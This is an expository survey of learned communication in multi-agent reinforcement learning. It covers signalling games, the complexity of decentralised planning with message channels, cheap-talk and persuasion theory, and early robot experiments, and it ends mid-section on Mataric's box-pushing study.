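# Messages as Actions in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning: What Emergent-Language Studies Show and Where They Fall Short

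## Messages as actions: the model and its terms

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. An agent is a program that receives observations and chooses actions, such as the controller of a robot or video game character. Since the 1990s, researchers have let such agents communicate by adding messages to the actions they can choose. The messages have no meaning at the start. The agents learn from reward what to send and how to respond, just as they learn how to move.

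### Reinforcement learning with one agent

A single agent learns in steps. It observes the state of its environment and picks an action; the environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. The standard model, the Markov decision process, assumes that the chances of each next state depend only on the present state and the action. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing, usually a probability for each action in each state. Its aim is to make the expected return as large as possible, where the return is the sum of all rewards from now on, with later ones counting for less:

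R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the next reward, and γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) gives the example of a corridor of three cells, with a reward of 1 for entering the rightmost. A step succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the agent where it was, and γ is 0.9. An agent that always steps right has an expected return of about 0.98 from the middle cell and 0.86 from the left one. It eventually gets the reward from either cell, but the return from the left cell is lower because the reward takes longer to reach and is discounted more.

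A learning agent does not know these probabilities in advance. Some algorithms estimate the return that follows each action in each state (its Q-value) and favour the action with the highest estimate. Others raise the probability of actions that were followed by high returns. With either method, the agent has to explore, meaning it must sometimes try an action that does not look best, because it learns nothing about actions it never takes.

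### Several agents with partial views

*A Survey of Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning with Graph Neural Network-Based Communication* (Cuzin-Rambaud, Matignon and Morge, 2026) describes predator-prey, a common test problem with several learners. Predators search a grid for a prey that stands still, each choosing among up, down, left, right and stay. Each predator sees only a small area rather than the full state, so it must rely on its own observations and its memory of earlier ones. What happens next depends on all the predators' moves together. A predator that reaches the prey stays there and collects reward until the episode ends, and the reward is higher when more predators arrive.

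The general model for such problems is the partially observable Markov game, which game theorists call a partially observable stochastic game. It has a set of states and a transition function T(s′ | s, a₁, …, aₙ), which gives the probability that state s′ follows state s when the n agents choose actions a₁ to aₙ. Each agent i has its own action set Aᵢ, observations and reward function rᵢ. Because rewards can differ between agents, the model covers cooperative games, competitive games, and mixed-motive games, where the agents' interests partly conflict. When all agents share one reward, the model becomes a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP.

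The simplest way to train several agents is independent learning, in which each agent runs a single-agent algorithm and treats the others as part of the environment. Garrido-Merchán states that this is sound if the other agents' policies are fixed, because their choices can then be folded into the transition probabilities, and the remaining agent faces an ordinary Markov decision process. While the others are also learning, those probabilities change and the guarantee no longer holds. A common remedy is centralised training with decentralised execution. The agents share information or gradients (the signals that adjust a neural network's parameters) during training, but act on local information afterwards.

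### Adding messages

A predator that has found the prey has, so far, no means of telling the others where it is. Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues (2019), in *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, give the usual form of the extension. Besides its environment actions Aᵢ, each agent i has a set of messages Mᵢ, and one step runs as follows:

1. Agent i receives its own observation, together with the messages that the other agents sent at the previous step.
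2. It picks an environment action aᵢ from Aᵢ and a message mᵢ from Mᵢ.
3. The environment moves to a new state according to T(s′ | s, a₁, …, aₙ), and each agent receives its reward rᵢ(s, a₁, …, aₙ).
4. The messages become part of what the other agents observe at the next step.

The transition function T and the rewards rᵢ do not depend directly on messages, so a message affects the world and the rewards only by changing how a receiver acts. The sender is the agent that emits a message, and the channel is the route messages take. A protocol is the sender's rule for choosing messages together with the receiver's rule for responding to them. If the state also records the messages in transit, the model is still a partially observable Markov game, with pairs (aᵢ, mᵢ) as actions.

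Agents may have reason to communicate even when they all see the whole state. They may face several equally good joint plans, and as Garrido-Merchán points out, the combination can be bad if each agent picks its part of a different plan. A message that announces an intention would help. Foerster, Assael and colleagues (2016) therefore went slightly too far in *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* when they held that agents have an incentive to communicate only when there are several of them and none sees the whole state.

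Designers set up an agent's choice of moves and messages in two ways. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) describes one action set divided into environment actions and communication actions, with no overlap. Taken literally, this means the agent picks one action per step and must give up a move to send a message. In the form that Eccles and colleagues use, the agent picks both an environment action and a message at each step, so it can speak without giving up a move.

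The difference also affects the size of the learning problem. A predator with five moves and four possible messages has nine options if it chooses from a single menu, but 20 if it chooses a move and a message together. Foerster and colleagues avoided the larger number by giving the agent's neural network separate outputs to score moves and messages. In this example, the network would need nine outputs instead of 20, and the agent would pick the best move and the best message separately. However, separate scores cannot capture that a message is worth sending only alongside a particular move. Training can still coordinate the two choices because both scores depend on the same observation.

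### The settings of the channel

The designer fixes the channel, and the agents learn how to use it. The size of the alphabet limits what a message can convey. One symbol from an alphabet of K can distinguish at most K cases, and a sequence of L symbols can distinguish at most K to the power L. In one task, Eccles and colleagues gave a sender 20 symbols to describe a handwritten digit, which was more than enough for each of the ten digits to have its own symbol. Other channels carry only one binary symbol per step, and some carry real numbers instead of symbols.

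Lowe and colleagues include a fixed cost per message in their model but set it to zero in their experiments. A zero cost gives what economists call cheap talk: messages that are costless, non-binding and unverifiable. But when an agent chooses between messages and moves from a single menu, sending a message is never quite costless, because the agent gives up a move to do so.

Message timing also varies. In the four steps above, a message arrives one step after the sender chooses it, so the receiver acts on slightly old information. In *Learning what to say and how precisely* (2025), each agent broadcasts a message before it acts, and the receivers take it into account when choosing their actions in the same step. A question and its answer would still take two steps, because each agent composes its message from its private observation before it receives the other agents' messages.

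The two remaining settings are noise, which can alter a message on its way, and the choice of recipients. A sender may broadcast to everyone, reach only the agents within a certain distance, choose whom to address, or pass everything through a central relay that combines the messages and sends something back. A relay is easy to arrange in a simulator. It requires perfect communication with every agent during execution, which Cuzin-Rambaud and colleagues consider realistic in a warehouse but not for a fleet of drones.

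*A survey of multi-agent deep reinforcement learning with communication* (Zhu, Dastani and Wang, 2024) sorted 41 published systems by settings of this kind. In 23 of them, communication was not explicitly limited by cost, capacity or noise, and only four dealt with corrupted messages. Much of the reported success therefore comes from channels with fewer limits than a radio link between real robots. *Communication Methods in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wittner, 2026) compared 29 publications and found that the best arrangement depends heavily on the problem.

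### Fixed protocols and signalling by ordinary actions

In most early work on communication in multi-agent reinforcement learning, as Foerster and colleagues noted, the designer fixed the protocol in advance. Predators might, for example, broadcast the coordinates of the prey as soon as they see it, and learn only how to move using that information. Such a protocol works from the first step of training and people can read it, but the designer has to know beforehand what is worth communicating.

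Many systems lie in between. Cuzin-Rambaud and colleagues distinguish four tasks: composing a message, deciding when and to whom to send it, combining the messages that arrive, and using the result. A designer can write a fixed rule for any of these and let the agents learn the rest. Agents that "learn to communicate" may therefore have learned only one part of the protocol.

Agents can also communicate without a message channel. Zhu and colleagues reserve the term explicit communication for messages that are separate from ordinary actions, and contrast it with one agent's action influencing what another observes. A predator that stands still on the prey shows any predator within sight where the prey is, whether or not it stands there for that purpose. It also earns reward by standing there, so it is hard to tell how much of the action's value comes from informing the others. Sending a separate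 message at each step largely removes this ambiguity, because the message has no other use.

### The Lewis signalling game

The smallest example of learned messages is the signalling game, which the philosopher David Lewis introduced in 1969 to show how a linguistic convention could arise without an earlier one. In the simplest version, chance picks one of two states, s₀ or s₁, with equal probability. The sender sees the state and sends message m₀ or m₁. The receiver sees only the message and takes action a₀ or a₁. Both players earn 1 if the action matches the state and 0 otherwise. In Markov game terms, the sender has only message actions, the receiver has only environment actions, and the two share one reward.

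A deterministic protocol assigns a message to each state and an action to each message. The sender has four possible rules and the receiver has four, which makes 16 protocols. Two of them, which Lewis called signalling systems, always succeed. In one, m₀ stands for s₀ and m₁ for s₁. In the other, the meanings are swapped. In both, the receiver takes the action that matches the state. The meanings are arbitrary at the start, as *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (2025) notes, so nothing in the game favours one system over the other. Two further protocols always fail because the receiver takes the wrong action for each message, as happens when a sender that learned one system meets a receiver that learned the other. The remaining 12 protocols succeed half the time, since either the sender uses one message for both states or the receiver takes the same action whatever the message.

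In a pooling outcome, the sender sends the same message in both states and the receiver takes the same action whatever the message. The sender gains nothing by starting to distinguish the states, because the receiver ignores its messages, and the receiver gains nothing by starting to respond to the messages, because they carry no information about the state. The outcome is therefore a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player gains by changing its own behaviour while the others keep theirs.

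Pooling succeeds more often when one state is more likely than the other, because the receiver can ignore the messages and always act for the likelier state. If that state has probability 0.9, the pair succeeds 90% of the time without communicating, and a perfect code would add only 10 percentage points. In *Signals*, Skyrms treats such unequal probabilities as an obstacle to the evolution of signalling.

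With three or more states, the players can also settle into partial pooling. Suppose that three states are equally likely and that the sender uses one message for s₀ and another for both s₁ and s₂. The receiver is right whenever the state is s₀ and has to guess between the other two, which gives a success rate of 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3. The unused message could distinguish s₁ from s₂, but if the receiver takes it to mean s₀, the sender gains nothing by using it for either state.

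| Outcome | States | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Signalling system (a working code) | two, equally likely | 1 |
| Messages ignored | two, equally likely | 0.5 |
| Receiver has the code backwards | two, equally likely | 0 |
| Messages ignored, receiver acts for the likelier state | two, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Partial pooling, two states share a message | three, equally likely | 2/3 |

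Very simple learning rules can produce a working code. *The efficacy of human learning in Lewis-Skyrms signaling games* (2021) describes one that uses urns. The sender has an urn for each state, with one ball for each message, and the receiver has an urn for each message, with one ball for each action. On every play, the sender draws a ball from the urn for the current state and sends that message. The receiver then draws a ball from the urn for that message and takes that action. After a success, each puts the ball back and adds a duplicate, so a first success raises the chance of the same draw from 1/2 to 2/3. After a failure, each only puts the ball back.

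Argiento and colleagues proved in 2009 that with two equally likely states this process almost surely converges to a signalling system. In simulations of larger games, however, about 9% of runs failed to reach a perfect code with three states, 21% with four and 59% with eight. The failed runs ended in some form of pooling.

Treating messages as actions is attractive because the urn rule is not specific to communication. An algorithm that can learn which way to move can also learn what to send, so no new algorithm is needed. But reward gives a sender little guidance until a receiver responds to its messages, which Eccles and colleagues describe as a joint exploration problem. Agents whose interests conflict also have little reason to send informative messages or to believe the ones they receive.

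## What theory proves about message channels

Theorists set learning aside and assume that every agent already knows the states, actions, messages and rewards. They ask what the best protocol would achieve or which protocols would be stable. Most of this work is about planning, which means computing policies from a known model, when the agents are a team with a shared reward, and comes from game theory when their interests conflict.

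### Communication as a decision with a price

Earlier models of decentralised control usually gave each agent the others' information automatically after a fixed delay. *Communication in Multi-agent Markov Decision Processes* (Xuan, Lesser and Zilberstein, 2000) instead made communication a decision for each agent. In its model, an agent sees only its own local state, such as its position. At each step, it first decides whether to communicate, which carries a penalty, and then chooses an environment action using what it has learned. Messages only report local states. A "tell" reveals the sender's state to the other agent, a "query" obtains the other agent's state, and a "sync" does both.

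In Xuan and colleagues' example, two robots start in opposite corners of a four-by-four grid. They must meet before a deadline, and they earn more for meeting earlier. A move succeeds with probability q; otherwise the robot slips into another neighbouring cell or stays where it is. Computing the best policy was infeasible even for this small problem, because a robot's decision can depend on everything it has seen, done and heard. The researchers instead compared two simple rules. Under "no news is good news", the robots agree on a meeting place, and if one falls behind, it calls the other and they choose a new place. Under "silent commitment", they agree on a place at the start and never communicate.

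Calling worked better than silence when calls were free, but worse once they cost enough. Silence overtook calling at a lower cost per call when moves were more reliable (q = 0.96 rather than 0.80), because messages had less uncertainty to remove. Silence was also slightly better under the tightest deadline, three steps, because a robot that had fallen behind had no time to follow a new plan. The comparison covers only two rules of thumb, so it doesn't show how much the best use of the channel would gain.

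Under the calling rule, a robot that hears nothing can infer that the other is on schedule. Becker, Carlin and colleagues (2009), in *Analyzing Myopic Approaches for Multi-Agent Communication*, showed what goes wrong when agents fail to draw such inferences from silence. They define the value of communicating as the expected gain in reward minus C, the penalty for communicating. In one of their examples, agent 1 finds an A or a B with equal probability. If agent 1 finds a B, agent 2 should change its plan, which raises the team's reward from 2 to 12. A message from agent 1 is then worth 10 − C. Agent 2 does not know what agent 1 found. If it assumes that agent 1 will never call, it values asking at 5 − C, so it asks whenever C is below 5. This call is unnecessary, because agent 1 would have called if it had found a B.

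### The Dec-POMDP and its extension with messages

In *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Agents*, Goldman and Zilberstein (2003) generalized the channel with message penalties by adding it to the Dec-POMDP, the standard model of a team with partial views. A Dec-POMDP has the states, environment actions and transition function of the partially observable Markov game, but all n agents share one reward. Planning also requires a known starting state, a horizon (the number of steps) and an observation function, which gives the probability of each combination of observations.

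An agent's policy assigns an action to every sequence of observations the agent might have made. Solving a Dec-POMDP means finding the set of policies, one per agent, that earns the highest expected total reward. A planner may compute all the policies together in advance, but each agent has to carry out its own using only what it has observed.

The extension, called a Dec-POMDP-Com, adds an alphabet Σ of messages and a function C_Σ that sets the penalty for sending each one. The alphabet includes a null message, which has no penalty and stands for silence. In each step the agents act, observe the result and then send messages, which arrive immediately. Each agent now has one rule for its environment actions and another for its messages. Both can depend on all its observations and all the messages it has received.

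The model leaves the meaning of messages open, so a symbol could serve as a report, a promise or an instruction. Goldman and Zilberstein found that no alphabet does better than one in which agents send their latest observation if three conditions hold: no agent influences what happens to another or what another observes, the agents' observations together reveal the full state, and every message reduces the reward by the same amount. Without the last condition, two robots arranging a meeting might do better to send one coordinate instead of two if the shorter message reduces the reward by less.

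### Turning messages into ordinary actions

Separate messages are convenient for analysis, but they do not extend the range of problems that the model covers. Goldman and Zilberstein showed this for a special case in which messages report observations. Seuken and Zilberstein (2005), in *Formal Models and Algorithms for Decentralized Control of Multiple Agents*, a report whose journal version appeared in 2008, gave a general proof. They turn any Dec-POMDP-Com into a plain Dec-POMDP in six steps:

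1. Split each time step into two halves. A marker in the state has the value 0 when the agents are to act and 1 when they are to communicate. This doubles the number of states.
2. Add the messages to the actions, so that agent i chooses from Aᵢ ∪ Σ. The marker determines which of the two kinds it can use.
3. Add received messages to the observations. Besides its ordinary observations, an agent can now observe any combination of n − 1 messages, one from each of the others.
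4. Adjust the transitions. After environment actions, the world changes with the same probabilities as before and the marker becomes 1. After messages, the world stays as it is and the marker returns to 0.
5. Adjust the observation function. After environment actions, the agents make their ordinary observations with the original probabilities. After messages, each agent observes exactly what the others sent.
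6. Move the costs into the reward. In the communication half, the team's reward is minus the total price of the messages sent.

Moves and messages are now in the same action set, but an agent can send a message without giving up a move because each time step has one half for moves and another for messages.

Events unfold the same way in both models, so a policy that is best in one is best in the other. The reverse translation is immediate, since a Dec-POMDP is a Dec-POMDP-Com with an empty alphabet. The only complication is the size of the new model. In a team of ten with four possible messages, each agent can receive 4⁹ = 262,144 combinations of messages from the others. Seuken and Zilberstein checked that this growth does not move the problem into a harder complexity class.

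The proof supports treating messages as actions, because any method that solves Dec-POMDPs can also handle a team with a channel. Adding a channel can still improve the best result a team can achieve. The Lewis game with two equally likely states is a Dec-POMDP with or without the message, but removing the message produces a different Dec-POMDP, and the best possible success rate falls from 1 to 0.5.

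### How hard it is to find the best protocol

Daniel Bernstein and colleagues proved in 2000 that deciding whether a Dec-POMDP has a joint policy that earns more than a given amount is NEXP-complete, even with only two agents. NEXP contains yes-or-no problems whose solutions can be exponentially long relative to the problem's description and can take exponentially long to check. A NEXP-complete problem belongs to this class and is as hard as any other in it. No algorithm can solve every Dec-POMDP in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size. Goldman and Zilberstein (2011) explain in *Communication-Based Decomposition Mechanisms for Decentralized MDPs* that researchers generally believe the worst cases need double-exponential time, in which the exponent itself grows exponentially.

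The tiger problem, a standard test, shows where the growth comes from. Two agents stand in front of two doors, one hiding a tiger and the other treasure. At each step, an agent can listen, open the left door or open the right one, and it then receives one of two possible observations, which may be misleading. A three-step plan has to cover 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 possible histories, so with three actions each agent has 3⁷ = 2,187 possible plans. A five-step plan has to cover 31 histories, which gives each agent about 600 trillion possible plans.

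Instead of storing its whole history, a single agent can keep a belief, which is the probability of each state given what it has seen. A team member cannot rely on a belief alone because it also has to predict its partner's actions, which depend on observations it has not seen.

Bernstein and colleagues' proof uses the problem of deciding whether a given set of tiles can cover a square board so that all neighbouring tiles match. In the corresponding Dec-POMDP, each of two agents sees a position on the board and names a tile for it without knowing the other's position. The team loses reward if the positions are the same but the tiles differ, or if the positions are neighbours and the tiles do not match. The agents can be sure of avoiding a loss only if they have agreed beforehand on a correct tiling of the whole board. The board can be enormous because the problem description gives its side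 length in binary, and 20 digits are enough for about a trillion squares. If messages were free, the agents could avoid this difficulty by telling each other their positions and then naming any two tiles that fit there.

In *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem*, Pynadath and Tambe (2011, first published in 2002) proved that when messages are free, arrive instantly and without error, and can each carry an agent's whole observation, no protocol does better than one in which all agents always share everything they observe. Agents that know all the observations can work out which messages they would have received under any other protocol, and can then act as they would have acted on receiving them. Full sharing therefore earns at least as much.

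Once everyone shares everything, the team can plan like a single agent that makes all the observations and controls all the actions. The difficulty then falls as follows:

| What the agents observe | Channel absent or costly | Channel free and instant |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent sees the full state | P-complete | P-complete |
| Their observations together reveal the state | NEXP-complete | P-complete |
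| Their observations together leave some doubt | NEXP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| They observe nothing | NP-complete | NP-complete |

P-complete problems can be solved in polynomial time. For NP-complete problems, an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, but researchers believe finding one can take much longer. PSPACE-complete problems need only polynomial memory, but probably exponential time. The channel makes no difference in the first and last rows because the agents either all know the state already or learn nothing about it, so they have nothing to report.

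When sending messages carries a penalty, planning is no easier in the worst case than with no channel, because the penalty may be so high that no agent sends any. Many special cases are easier. Goldman and Zilberstein showed that the complexity drops to NP if agents do not affect each other's movements or observations, their combined observations determine the state, and every exchange reveals that state to all of them. Each agent then needs to remember only the last exchange and its own current state.

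In the results for free messages, "polynomial" means polynomial in the size of the joint problem, which grows exponentially with the number of agents. For example, five agents with five moves each have 5⁵ = 3,125 joint actions. A real channel may also be too narrow to carry whole observations. Theorems from 2026 on rate-limited messages address this limit.

### Leaving the meaning to the optimiser

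If messages are ordinary actions, a planner can choose what they mean. In *Decentralized Planning under Uncertainty for Teams of Communicating Agents*, Spaan, Gordon and Vlassis (2006) built a planner in which each agent picks an environment action and a message together, and the others receive the message one step later. The designer doesn't assign meanings to the messages. Instead, a message means the set of situations in which the sender's policy would send it. The receiver knows that policy, so it can infer those situations from the message and update its beliefs.

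Spaan and colleagues tested the planner on a problem called Heaven or Hell. The agents earn 10 for meeting in one of two places, "heaven", and lose 10 for meeting in the other, "hell". They don't know which is which, but an agent can find out by visiting a "priest", for a penalty of 2. In the computed policies for two agents, one agent always visited the priest. If the penalty for sending a message was 2 or less, that agent told its partner where heaven was. If the penalty was higher, the partner went to one of the places without knowing which it was, and the informed agent joined it only if the place was heaven. This second solution may not have been the best. Spaan and colleagues noted that with a very high message penalty it could be optimal for both agents to visit the priest, and their method guarantees only a local optimum, a result that no agent can improve by changing its policy alone.

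In a second test, two robots searched a three-by-three grid for a stationary opponent and had to tag it at the same moment. A robot could detect the opponent only from the same cell. When the penalty for sending a message was below 0.05, a robot sent one on finding the opponent, and its partner went straight there. The partner knew the robot's search route and could infer the cell from the time of the message, so the message did not need to contain the location. The same symbol meant different places at different steps.

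### Channels that are only sometimes available

In the models so far, an agent can use the channel at any time if it accepts the penalty. In *A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control*, Al-Husseini, Kochenderfer and Wray (2026) let the chance of communicating depend on the state and on the agents' own actions. For example, an aircraft might lose contact in an area with jamming, so a planner has to consider how a route affects later communication. When agents can communicate, they share everything they know. Al-Husseini and colleagues proved that this model is also equivalent to the Dec-POMDP and the Dec-POMDP-Com, and that it is NEXP-complete.

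They also wrote an exact planner and compared the best expected rewards for teams that could never share information, could share it some of the time, or could always share it:

| Problem | Steps | Never | Sometimes | Always |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 10 | 15.18 | 34.72 | 60.51 |
| Firefighting | 5 | −7.07 | −7.07 | −6.98 |
| Box pushing | 5 | 107.73 | 109.09 | 109.09 |
| Medical evacuation at sea | 7 | 3.27 | 6.36 | 6.62 |
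| Mars rovers, link at survey site | 6 | 18.62 | 18.62 | 20.07 |
| Mars rovers, link at drill site | 6 | 18.62 | 20.06 | 20.07 |

The value of a channel evidently depends on the task. Firefighters gained almost nothing even from constant sharing, while evacuation crews with an intermittent link earned about 96% of the fully connected team's reward. For the Mars rovers, a link at the drill site helped nearly as much as a permanent one, and a link at the survey site didn't help at all over six steps. These comparisons are exact, but the problems are small, with none running for more than ten steps. Even at that size, some calculations exceeded 16 gigabytes of memory.

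### When sender and receiver want different things

In a team, a sender has no reason to mislead a receiver, since both earn the same reward. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, asked how much a sender can convey when interests differ and messages are cheap talk. In their best-known example, the state θ is a number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. The sender sees θ and sends a message, and the receiver then chooses a number a. Their rewards are:

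receiver: −(a − θ)²  sender: −(a − θ − b)²

The receiver wants a to equal θ, while the sender wants a to equal θ + b, where b is the bias. For example, the sender could be a department that knows what a project needs but always wants a somewhat larger budget than head office, the receiver, would choose.

Crawford and Sobel proved that in any equilibrium with a positive bias, the sender in effect divides the range into a limited number of intervals and reveals only which one contains θ. The receiver chooses the midpoint of that interval. Exact honesty is not stable because the sender would report θ + b if the receiver took every report at face value. If the receiver then subtracted b from each report, the sender would add more.

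The bias determines how many intervals are possible. Let tᵢ be the boundary between two neighbouring intervals, which run from tᵢ₋₁ to tᵢ and from tᵢ to tᵢ₊₁. A sender whose state is exactly tᵢ must be indifferent between the two messages, or senders just to one side of the boundary would switch. Its preferred action, tᵢ + b, must therefore lie halfway between the two midpoints:

tᵢ + b = ½ × [(tᵢ₋₁ + tᵢ)/2 + (tᵢ + tᵢ₊₁)/2]

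Rearranging this gives

tᵢ₊₁ − tᵢ = (tᵢ − tᵢ₋₁) + 4b

so each interval is longer than the one below it by 4b. If there are N intervals and the first has length L, the lengths add up to NL + 2N(N − 1)b, which must equal 1. Since L has to be positive, N intervals are possible only if 2N(N − 1)b < 1.

When b = 1/20, the left-hand side is 0.6 for N = 3 and 1.2 for N = 4, so at most three intervals are possible. The first has length (1 − 0.6)/3, or about 0.133, and each of the next two is 0.2 longer than the one before. The cuts fall near 0.133 and 0.467, and the receiver chooses about 0.067, 0.3 or 0.733. The sender is least precise about high values, which are the ones it is tempted to claim. When b = 1/4, two intervals are impossible because the left-hand side is 2 × 2 × 1 × 1/4 = 1, and it must be below 1. Only a babbling equilibrium remains, in which messages carry no information and the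 receiver always chooses 0.5.

| Bias b | Most intervals possible | Receiver's expected loss with that many |
|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 7 | 0.003 |
| 1/20 | 3 | 0.016 |
| 1/10 | 2 | 0.031 |
| 1/4 | 1 (babbling) | 0.083 |

Even with 20 symbols, a sender with b = 1/20 cannot produce more than three different responses. The same bias also allows an equilibrium with two intervals, cut at 0.4, and there is always a babbling equilibrium. Before θ is drawn, both players expect to do best with three intervals, but each of these equilibria is stable once the players are in it.

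The exact numbers depend on all states being equally likely and losses being squared. The limit also applies only to a single message from one sender. Vijay Krishna and John Morgan showed in 2004 that several rounds of two-way talk can convey more.

### When a receiver should believe cheap talk

In *Cheap Talk* (1996), Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin call a statement self-signalling if the speaker wants others to believe it only when it is true. In one of their examples, a job applicant knows her ability, and an employer can give her a demanding or an undemanding job. If she is better off in the job that suits her ability, the employer can believe what she says about it. But if she wants the demanding job whatever her ability, the employer learns nothing from her claim to have high ability.

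Farrell and Rabin use a second test for announcements about future actions. An announcement is self-committing if the speaker would want to carry it out once others believed it. The two tests can disagree, as in a game from Robert Aumann. Two hunters each choose to hunt stag or hare. Both earn 9 if they hunt stag together and 7 if they both hunt hare. If they choose differently, the stag hunter gets 0 and the hare hunter 8. "I will hunt stag" is self-committing, because a hunter whose partner believes it earns 9 by keeping to it and 8 by breaking it. But it is not self-signalling, because a hunter who plans to hunt hare also wants the partner to hunt stag, which raises the hare hunter's reward from 7 to 8. Aumann concluded that the announcement conveys nothing. Farrell and Rabin accepted the force of his argument, but they expected that talk would often help such hunters anyway.

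Both tests require a common language in which "I will hunt stag" already has a meaning. Agents that start with meaningless symbols would have to develop a code before a receiver could judge whether a statement was credible, and a sender whose interests conflict with the receiver's may have little reason to help develop it.

### What cost, verification and commitment change

More information can get through if messages are costly, verifiable or binding.

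Message costs help if they are higher for senders who would lie. Michael Spence made this argument in *Job Market Signaling* (1973), with education as the costly message. Suppose strong and weak candidates would both gain 2 if an employer believed they were strong, and a qualification costs a strong candidate 1 and a weak one 3. Only strong candidates will obtain it, so it is informative. A uniform cost would separate the candidates only if they stood to gain different amounts. In this example, both would obtain the qualification at a cost of 1, and neither would at a cost of 3. In a team, adding a cost to messages can only reduce what the agents earn, because their messages are credible without it.

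Verification can have an even stronger effect, as Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed in 1981. Suppose the sender with b = 1/4, whose cheap talk conveys nothing, can now prove the value of θ or stay silent but cannot lie. If every sender stayed silent, the receiver would choose 0.5, and a sender with θ = 0.9 would do better to prove it. Once senders with high values disclose them, the average θ among silent senders falls, so those with the next-highest values disclose theirs. The process continues until the receiver learns practically every value. The argument requires the receiver to know that the sender has proof. If some senders have no proof, those who could prove a low value can stay silent and be mistaken for them.

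Under commitment, the sender chooses its reporting rule before it sees θ and must follow it afterwards. Whatever the rule, the receiver responds to each message with the average of the states that lead to it, and the sender's expected loss equals the receiver's plus b². The sender therefore minimizes its loss by committing to reveal θ exactly. With b = 1/4, its expected loss falls from about 0.146 under babbling to 0.0625. The rule has to be binding because the sender would still like to exaggerate once it sees θ.

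Commitment does not always lead to full disclosure. In *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow describe a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible. Thirty percent of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts when guilt is at least 50% likely. The prosecutor commits to an investigation that gives a "guilty" result for every guilty defendant and for three in seven of the innocent ones. A "guilty" result then means a 50% chance of guilt, so a rational judge who knows how the investigation works convicts 60% of defendants, twice as many as are guilty.

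Designers of multi-agent systems can impose similar conditions by penalizing the sender for messages, checking messages against the sender's observations, or fixing the sender's policy before the receiver responds. Training experiments are needed to test whether rivals that learn by trial and error would respond as the theory predicts.

### Whether learners would find these protocols

Proofs of this kind establish which protocols exist, how well the best ones perform and which are stable, but not that learning agents would arrive at any of them. For instance, with a bias of 1/20, Crawford and Sobel's game has stable outcomes with one, two and three intervals, and the equilibrium conditions do not determine which one a pair of learners would reach.

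The gap exists even when agents share the same interests. A planner that searches over complete joint policies can change the sender's and receiver's rules together, so it can compare a working code with sending no messages. Spaan and colleagues used a method that needs less computation, improving one agent at a time while the others keep their policies. They found that agents would never begin to send messages this way, because a message has no value until the other agent has learned to use it. They therefore supplied a fixed initial rule, such as always sending the latest observation, and let the receivers adapt to it. Only then did they adjust which messages to send, based on whether each message's benefit justified the penalty for sending it.

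## Robot and simulation experiments from 1993 to 2008

Researchers were training agents by trial and error to use messages more than a decade before Spaan and colleagues built their planner. These earlier researchers also had to get communication started, and to do so, most set part of the protocol by hand and let the agents learn the rest.

### Messages with fixed content

Tan (1993), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether agents that share information learn to hunt better than agents that learn alone. Hunters on a small grid used Q-learning to chase prey that moved at random, and they could see prey only within a limited distance. In the first test, Tan gave one hunter a scout, which wandered at random and could not catch prey. At every step, the scout sent the hunter its latest action and anything it saw. The hunter knew where the scout had started, so it could track the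 scout's position and work out where the prey was. It used the scout's report only when it saw no prey itself. The hunter caught prey in fewer steps with a scout than without one, and the gain was larger when the scout could see farther.

Tan then replaced the scout with a second hunter, and each hunter reported to the other. Far-sighted pairs caught prey faster than hunters that did not communicate. Pairs with the shortest range of sight did worse during training, because a short-sighted hunter could not stay with the prey long enough for its partner to learn to catch up.

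In a harder version with two prey, a capture required both hunters. Hunters that learned independently tended to head straight for a prey, and they failed when they chose different ones. Hunters that could see each other did better. Those that also exchanged sightings did best in the end, but they learned slowest at first because extra information makes the learning problem larger. A hunter that sees two cells in every direction has to distinguish 26 situations (25 positions of the prey, and no prey in sight). If it tracks a partner in the same way, the number rises to 26 × 26 = 676.

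The hunters learned only how to move. Tan decided what they sent and had them send it at every step, and left for future work the question of whether agents could learn to communicate.

In *Communication in Reactive Multiagent Robotic Systems*, Balch and Arkin (1994) programmed both the messages and the responses, so their robots did not learn. They compared three levels of communication on three tasks: carrying objects home, working on objects in place, and covering an area as a lawnmower does. Communication helped greatly on some tasks and made little difference on others. Where it helped, the simplest messages worked almost as well as the most complex ones. These results came from thousands of simulated runs, and trials on real robots supported them.

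### Rewards for the correct response

In 1993, Holly Yanco and Lynn Andrea Stein had two robots, Ernie and Bert, develop their own code. The robots had a small vocabulary, learned what its signals meant through reinforcement learning, and had to coordinate by copying a leader's behaviour. Yanco's master's thesis, *Robot communication* (1994), gives the fullest account. Some of the robots' later languages were context-dependent, so the same signal could call for different actions in different situations. Others were compositional, so a message's meaning was built from the meanings of its parts.

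Allen, Goldman and Zilberstein pointed out in *Learning to Communicate in Decentralized Systems* (2005) that Yanco's robots earned reward for predetermined "correct" responses to messages. The designer had to know the right response to each situation and score the robots against it, as in a Lewis game, where players score a point whenever the action matches the state. This made learning easier than in a task such as hunting, where reward comes later and depends on many moves, so a useful message can go unrewarded because of a bad move. Yanco's results show that real robots can settle on a code when someone grades each exchange, but not that they would do so when reward depends only on the outcome of a longer task.

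### Learning when to send

Mataric (1997) based reward on the robots' progress in a physical task. In the first of two experiments, two six-legged robots had to push a box to a bright light. The box was too large for either robot to push there alone. Each had whiskers that detected contact with the box and five sensors that gave the approximate direction and distance of the light. Neither could sense the other robot or the angle of the box. They exchanged readings over the radio, which gave them information about two points along the box.

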